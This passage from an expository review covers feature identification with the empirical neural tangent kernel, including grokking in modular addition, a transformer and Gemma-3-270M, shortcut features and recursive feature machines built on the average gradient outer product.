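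In *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, Tsilivis and Kempe (2022) treated each term of the sum above as a feature. They wanted to separate features that survive tiny, deliberate changes to an image from features that are useful but fragile. According to *Robust Feature Inference* (2023), which also offers a proof, the robust features belonged to the largest eigenvalues, and networks learned them first. Tsilivis and Kempe also found that the empirical NTK settles much earlier in training on deliberately altered images than in standard training.

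### Addition modulo 29

In *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, Jennifer Lin applied the idea to networks whose features are already known. The first version appeared in October 2025, and a 2026 version added a transformer and a language model.

The main test case was a network that adds two numbers a and b modulo 29, so that 20 + 15 gives 6. Its input is a list of 58 zeros and ones that marks a and b, and its 512 hidden units square their inputs. Lin trained it on 70 per cent of the 841 possible pairs. Some time after the network had fitted the training pairs perfectly, its accuracy on the other pairs jumped from 0 to 100 per cent between epochs 75 and 100, a delayed improvement known as grokking.

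Earlier work by Gromov had established how such a network solves the task. The hidden units compute waves in a and in b, such as cos(2πka/29), with frequencies k from 1 to 14. Squaring a sum of two waves produces their product, and

2 cos u cos v = cos(u + v) + cos(u − v)

so the squares contain waves in a + b and in a − b. The output layer combines them so that the waves in a + b reinforce each other at the right answer and most of the rest cancels.

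Each of the four families of waves, in a, b, a + b and a − b, has 28 members, with a cosine and a sine for each frequency. At the end of training, the kernel's eigenvalues formed two groups of 56, each followed by a sharp drop. Lin measured the overlap of each group with each family on a scale from 0 to 28. The first group contained the waves in a and b, with an overlap of 27.54 for a. The second contained the waves in a + b and a − b, with an overlap of 26.53 for a + b. Random vectors scored about 1.8. Networks for addition modulo 19, 23 and 31 also had two groups of the expected sizes.

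The match is less specific than it looks. The number a has only 29 possible values, so the 28 waves in a can be combined to give any pattern that depends on a alone and averages to zero. The first group therefore shows only that each leading eigenvector is a pattern in a, a pattern in b, or a sum of the two, not that these patterns are waves. By the same argument, the waves in a + b can produce any pattern that depends only on the right answer, so that part of the second group shows that the kernel now groups pairs by their answer. The patterns in a − b are stronger evidence of the known solution, because its squaring step produces them even though the answer doesn't depend on a − b.

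In the first version, Lin rotated the eigenvectors within each group to make them vary as smoothly as possible from one integer to the next, and the results matched individual waves. But this rotation would turn the space of all patterns in *a* into waves regardless of which network produced it.

### A late change in the features

The first group is already present before training. The kernel of the first layer contains the factor ⟨x, x′⟩, which counts how many of the two numbers a pair shares with another pair. With random weights, the kernel's nonzero entries are roughly equal by symmetry, and a matrix with this symmetry has waves as eigenvectors. Lin suggests that one could perhaps have predicted the network's use of waves from the initial kernel. But the initial kernel doesn't depend on the labels, so the same group would be there if the task were multiplication or the answers were random.

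The second group is the learned one. In *Finding features in neural networks with the empirical NTK* (2025), a forum post about the first version, Lin reports that it emerged late, at about epoch 90, together with the jump in accuracy. The eigenvectors changed gradually, starting to align with the waves in a + b and a − b well before the jump and continuing afterwards, while their eigenvalues rose sharply at the jump. In the 2026 version, the alignment with the waves in a + b rises fastest near the onset of the jump.

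This is a clear exception to the claim that features settle early. When the network had fitted its training data, half of its 112 leading eigenvectors had not yet reached their final prominence or form. Anyone reading the features then would have found only the group that comes with the architecture and the data. A fixed kernel could still describe the network after the jump, but neither perfect training accuracy nor a long plateau on new data shows that the kernel has settled. Grokking usually appears in small, artificial tasks like this one, so we can't infer from this result how often ordinary networks change this late.

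### A transformer and a small language model

Lin's transformer, trained on the same task, gives a stricter test. A transformer like this uses only a few frequencies, which differ between training runs. The main run used two, k = 1 and k = 12. Waves at these frequencies span only four dimensions, so a match singles out particular waves. Lin computed a separate kernel from the gradients of each set of weights because the layers' contributions to the kernel differ in size by orders of magnitude.

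| Weights | Eigenvectors | Matching waves | Overlap, out of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention values and outputs | first five | a and b | 3.86 |
| Feed-forward block, first layer | first five | a and b | 3.89 |
| Feed-forward block, second layer | first five | a and b | 3.90 |
| Feed-forward block, second layer | next four | a + b | 3.94 |
| Output layer | first five | a + b | 3.97 |
| Output layer | next four | a and b | 3.92 |

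Random vectors scored at most 0.16. In four further runs, the 24 overlaps ranged from 38 to 98 per cent of the maximum, with 22 above half. Not all of these runs had converged, and most had no sharp gaps between eigenvalues to mark where a group ends.

Most of this success does not need the NTK. Lin's formulas show that the output layer's kernel is just the inner product of the activations that enter that layer:

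K(x, x′) = ⟨r(x), r(x′)⟩

Its eigenvectors are therefore what principal component analysis (PCA), a standard method for finding the directions in which data vary most, would give for those activations if we didn't first subtract their average. The same holds for the second layer of the feed-forward block, up to a constant factor. Four of the six rows in the table could have come from this method, which requires much less computation. In earlier layers, the kernel also contains gradients, which depend on how the rest of the network uses the activations.

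The largest test compared the two methods on Gemma-3-270M, a language model with 18 layers. Lin chose 1,024 passages from a collection of simple children's stories, 128 for each of eight parts of speech of the next word. For each layer, Lin computed 25 leading eigenvectors of the kernel and 25 principal components of the activations. Lin then tested whether any of them could detect a grammatical property of the word the model was about to predict, using half the passages to choose the best candidate and the other half to score it. The score is the chance that a random passage with the property ranks above a random one without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

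| Property of the predicted word | Best NTK eigenvector | Best principal component |
|---|---|---|
| Noun | 0.994 | 0.964 |
| Verb | 0.968 | 0.934 |
| Determiner, such as "the" | 0.758 | 0.717 |
| Plural | 0.799 | 0.718 |
| Past tense | 0.957 | 0.951 |
| Third person | 0.841 | 0.859 |
| Average of all 14 properties | 0.888 | 0.854 |

The NTK did better on 13 of the 14 properties. With three new draws of passages, it did better on 14 of 14, 11 of 14 and 11 of 13. The advantage is consistent but small, and it may not come only from the kernel's gradients. The kernel used the output weights of each feed-forward block, so it drew on the activations inside the block, while the principal components came from the activations after it. The properties also describe the model's output, which favours a method that uses gradients from the output.

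Memory and computation limit larger tests. For 1,000 passages, 100 million parameters and 100 outputs, the table of gradients would take 40,000 gigabytes. To avoid storing it, Lin uses the Lanczos algorithm, which finds the leading eigenvectors by repeatedly multiplying the kernel matrix by a vector. Each multiplication takes one backward and one forward pass of derivatives over the data, and finding 25 eigenvectors takes about 50 multiplications. Gemma's vocabulary of 262,144 word pieces would still make the kernel far too large, so Lin worked with the 640 activations that determine the output instead.

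The researcher must also decide how many eigenvectors to keep. The research agenda *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026), which Lin co-wrote, argues that such a cutoff should match the finest detail at which the network has learned any structure. It warns that a language model's levels of detail may not correspond to the order of a kernel's eigenvalues.

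### Shortcuts and large clusters

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but not elsewhere, such as a watery background in photographs of waterbirds. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, Lim and colleagues argue that shortcuts have large eigenvalues when most training examples share them.

Their theorem concerns linear networks, whose infinite-width kernel is proportional to ⟨x, x′⟩. The data form clusters, where cluster k contains a share πₖ of the examples and has mean μₖ. If the means are at right angles to each other, each cluster has an eigenfunction that measures how far an input lies along its mean. The eigenvalue is

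λₖ = s + πₖ‖μₖ‖²

where s is the average variance within the clusters. A cluster with more examples has a larger eigenvalue, so the network learns it faster. Lim and colleagues also calculated how much weight the trained network gives to each direction under squared loss:

wₖ = πₖ‖μₖ‖ / (s + πₖ‖μₖ‖²), up to its sign

This also increases with the size of the cluster. For two clusters with means of length one, holding 95 and 5 per cent of the data, the formulas give:

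| Variance s | Eigenvalues | Ratio | Weights | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.951 and 0.051 | 18.6 | 0.999 and 0.980 | 1.02 |
| 0.01 | 0.96 and 0.06 | 16 | 0.99 and 0.83 | 1.2 |
| 0.1 | 1.05 and 0.15 | 7 | 0.90 and 0.33 | 2.7 |

The larger cluster has the larger eigenvalue and gets more weight from the network, but the ratio between the weights shrinks as the ratio between the eigenvalues grows. When the eigenvalues are furthest apart, the network gives the two clusters almost equal weight. An eigenvalue therefore indicates how fast a linear network learns a feature, but is a poor measure of how much the trained network relies on it.

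The formula for the eigenvalues doesn't include the labels. In this linear setting, the eigenfunctions are the principal components of the inputs, computed without subtracting the average, and any large cluster gets a large eigenvalue whether or not it provides a shortcut. If the same tendency holds in other networks, the choice of data also affects which eigenvectors have the largest eigenvalues. Lin's passages were balanced across parts of speech, which may have helped parts of speech stand out in both methods.

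Lim and colleagues then tested nonlinear networks. In a small convolutional network, features with large eigenvalues responded to a patch added to the corner of handwritten digits, to the background behind birds, and to the edges of faces when the task was to recognise blonde hair. They also measured how well the empirical NTK aligned with a shortcut label and with the true label, using the same measure as Atanasov and colleagues. For photographs, they inspected the network's predictions on test images and used the label it usually gave each group of images as that group's shortcut label. The kernel aligned more closely with the shortcut labels, but for birds under cross-entropy loss the average difference over five runs was 0.015, smaller than the spread of 0.045. The difference was clearer for coloured digits, at 0.098 with a spread of 0.013.

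Pretraining changed which feature a ResNet-18 relied on to classify photographs of dogs and cats in which most of the cats were dark. A network trained from scratch relied on colour, and its kernel aligned more closely with the colour-based shortcut than with the true label. A network pretrained on ImageNet, which contains many dogs and cats, relied more on the animal, and its kernel aligned more closely with the true label. The alignment was thus a good guide to which feature each network used.

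It failed when Lim and colleagues shrank the birds by 40 per cent and trained a new network. The network's predictions ended up closer to the background than to the true label, the species group, but the kernel aligned more with the true label than with the background. Most of the training birds were landbirds, so the network first learned to call every bird a landbird, and the true label was closer to that answer than the background was. Someone looking for shortcuts among the best-aligned labels would have missed the network's reliance on the background.

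### Kernel machines that learn their own features

If an ordinary kernel machine cannot learn features because its kernel is fixed, one remedy is to update the kernel between fits. Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, proposed a way to do this based on the average gradient outer product (AGOP) of a model f:

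G = (1/n) Σᵢ ∇ₓf(xᵢ) ∇ₓf(xᵢ)ᵀ

G uses gradients with respect to the input, whereas the NTK uses gradients with respect to the parameters. G has one row and one column for each input coordinate. Its diagonal contains the average squared slope for each coordinate, and its leading eigenvectors are the input directions along which the output changes most.

They conjectured that in every layer of a trained network, WᵀW is proportional to the AGOP with respect to the layer's input, where W is the layer's weight matrix. On 121 tabular data sets, the median correlation between the two matrices was above 0.85. Some of this agreement may follow from the network's structure. The network depends on a layer's input h only through Wh, so the AGOP always has the form WᵀBW, where B is the average outer product of the gradients with respect to Wh. If B were a multiple of the identity matrix, the two matrices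 would be exactly proportional.

The AGOP can be computed for any differentiable model, and this led to the recursive feature machine (RFM):

1. Start with M equal to the identity matrix.
2. Fit a kernel machine whose kernel depends on M, such as exp(−(x − x′)ᵀM(x − x′)/L), where L sets the width of the kernel.
3. Compute the AGOP of the fitted model.
4. Replace M with a power of the AGOP, and return to step 2.

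*Breaking Data Symmetry is Needed For Generalization in Feature Learning Kernels* (2026) describes the square root as the common choice of power. Suppose the average squared slope is 4 along one coordinate and 1 along another, with no cross terms. Taking the square root gives M diagonal entries of 2 and 1, so in the next round the squared distance weights the squared difference in the first coordinate twice as heavily as that in the second. Radhakrishnan and colleagues reported in 2022 that RFMs achieved the best results to date on two collections of tabular data sets.

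RFMs can also show grokking. In *Emergence in non-neural models* (2024), Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues trained them on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division modulo 61. Every round fitted the training data exactly, but accuracy on new pairs stayed near zero for about eight rounds and then rose quickly to 100 per cent. Since the fit never changed, only the change in M could explain the jump. M had been moving steadily towards a striped form, in which each row of a block repeats the row above it, shifted by one place. For multiplication and division, the stripes appeared only after Mallinar and colleagues reordered the numbers by their discrete logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition.

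They then supplied the features directly by transforming the inputs with random matrices of the striped form. With these inputs, ordinary kernel machines with a fixed kernel learned the tasks easily, and neural networks needed far less training. A fixed kernel is therefore enough for modular arithmetic once it has the right features. The difficult part is finding them, which an RFM does by changing its kernel.

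Each round of an RFM produces an exact kernel machine, so RFMs are a useful comparison for the argument about networks. But the earlier rounds adapt the last kernel to the labels, as training adapts a network's final kernel, so finding the effect of removing an example would mean repeating every round. The learned features can be read from M without repeating the rounds.

Recent theory explains how a poor first fit can lead to good features, and when it may not. *Average Gradient Outer Product in kernel regression provably recovers the central subspace* (2026) studies targets that depend on only a few directions in the input. The first fit mostly captures the simple, low-degree part of the target, but its AGOP already identifies the relevant directions, and one update then amplifies them. *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering* (2026) analyses a setting in which the relevant directions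 receive a vanishing share of the AGOP's total, even when the AGOP is averaged over unlimited new data. These results need not conflict. If one relevant direction has a value of 10 and 999 others have a value of 1 each, the relevant one ranks first with only about 1 per cent of the total. The negative result also does not cover the case where the AGOP reuses the training inputs, as RFMs normally do.

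### Changing a feature to see if the network uses it

Alignment with a known feature does not show that a network relies on it. Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested reliance in one network that recognised lipstick in photographs of faces with 90.8 per cent accuracy. Its AGOP unexpectedly highlighted the eyes. Accuracy fell by 3.7 percentage points when they replaced the lips in every test image with those of one person, and by 27.2 points when they replaced the eye region marked by the AGOP. This is direct evidence that the network used the eyes, though the size of the drop may also depend on how much of the face each replacement covered and how unnatural the result looked.

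In another experiment, researchers kept only the 2 per cent of pixel values that ranked highest in the first layer's WᵀW and trained new networks on them. These networks were often more accurate than networks trained on whole images. This shows that the selected pixels contained enough information for the task, but it is weaker evidence of how the original network used them.

Directions in a layer are also easy to change. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) fits RFMs to a model's internal activations and takes the eigenvectors of the AGOP as "concept vectors", which can be used to steer the model's behaviour. *Exact Dynamics and Finite-Sample Trajectory Recovery of Linear Recursive Feature Machines* (2026) lists steering and monitoring among the main current uses of RFMs, along with tabular data and faster optimisation.

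An NTK eigenvector alone doesn't identify which activations to change, because it only assigns numbers to inputs. In the first version of the paper, Lin started from random inputs and changed them to raise an eigenvector's score. For waves in b, the resulting inputs had as many peaks as the wave's frequency, so someone who didn't know the solution might have guessed it. But this procedure doesn't show whether the network's answers depend on the kernel's score. Lin describes the results as correlational and reports no test in which changing a feature found this way changed the model's behaviour.

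Such a test would be simple for the transformer's output layer. Each eigenvector v of that layer's kernel corresponds to a direction in the activations, the sum of vᵢr(xᵢ) over the data. One could remove the directions that match the waves in a + b, test whether the transformer can still add, and compare the effect with that of removing the same number of random directions.
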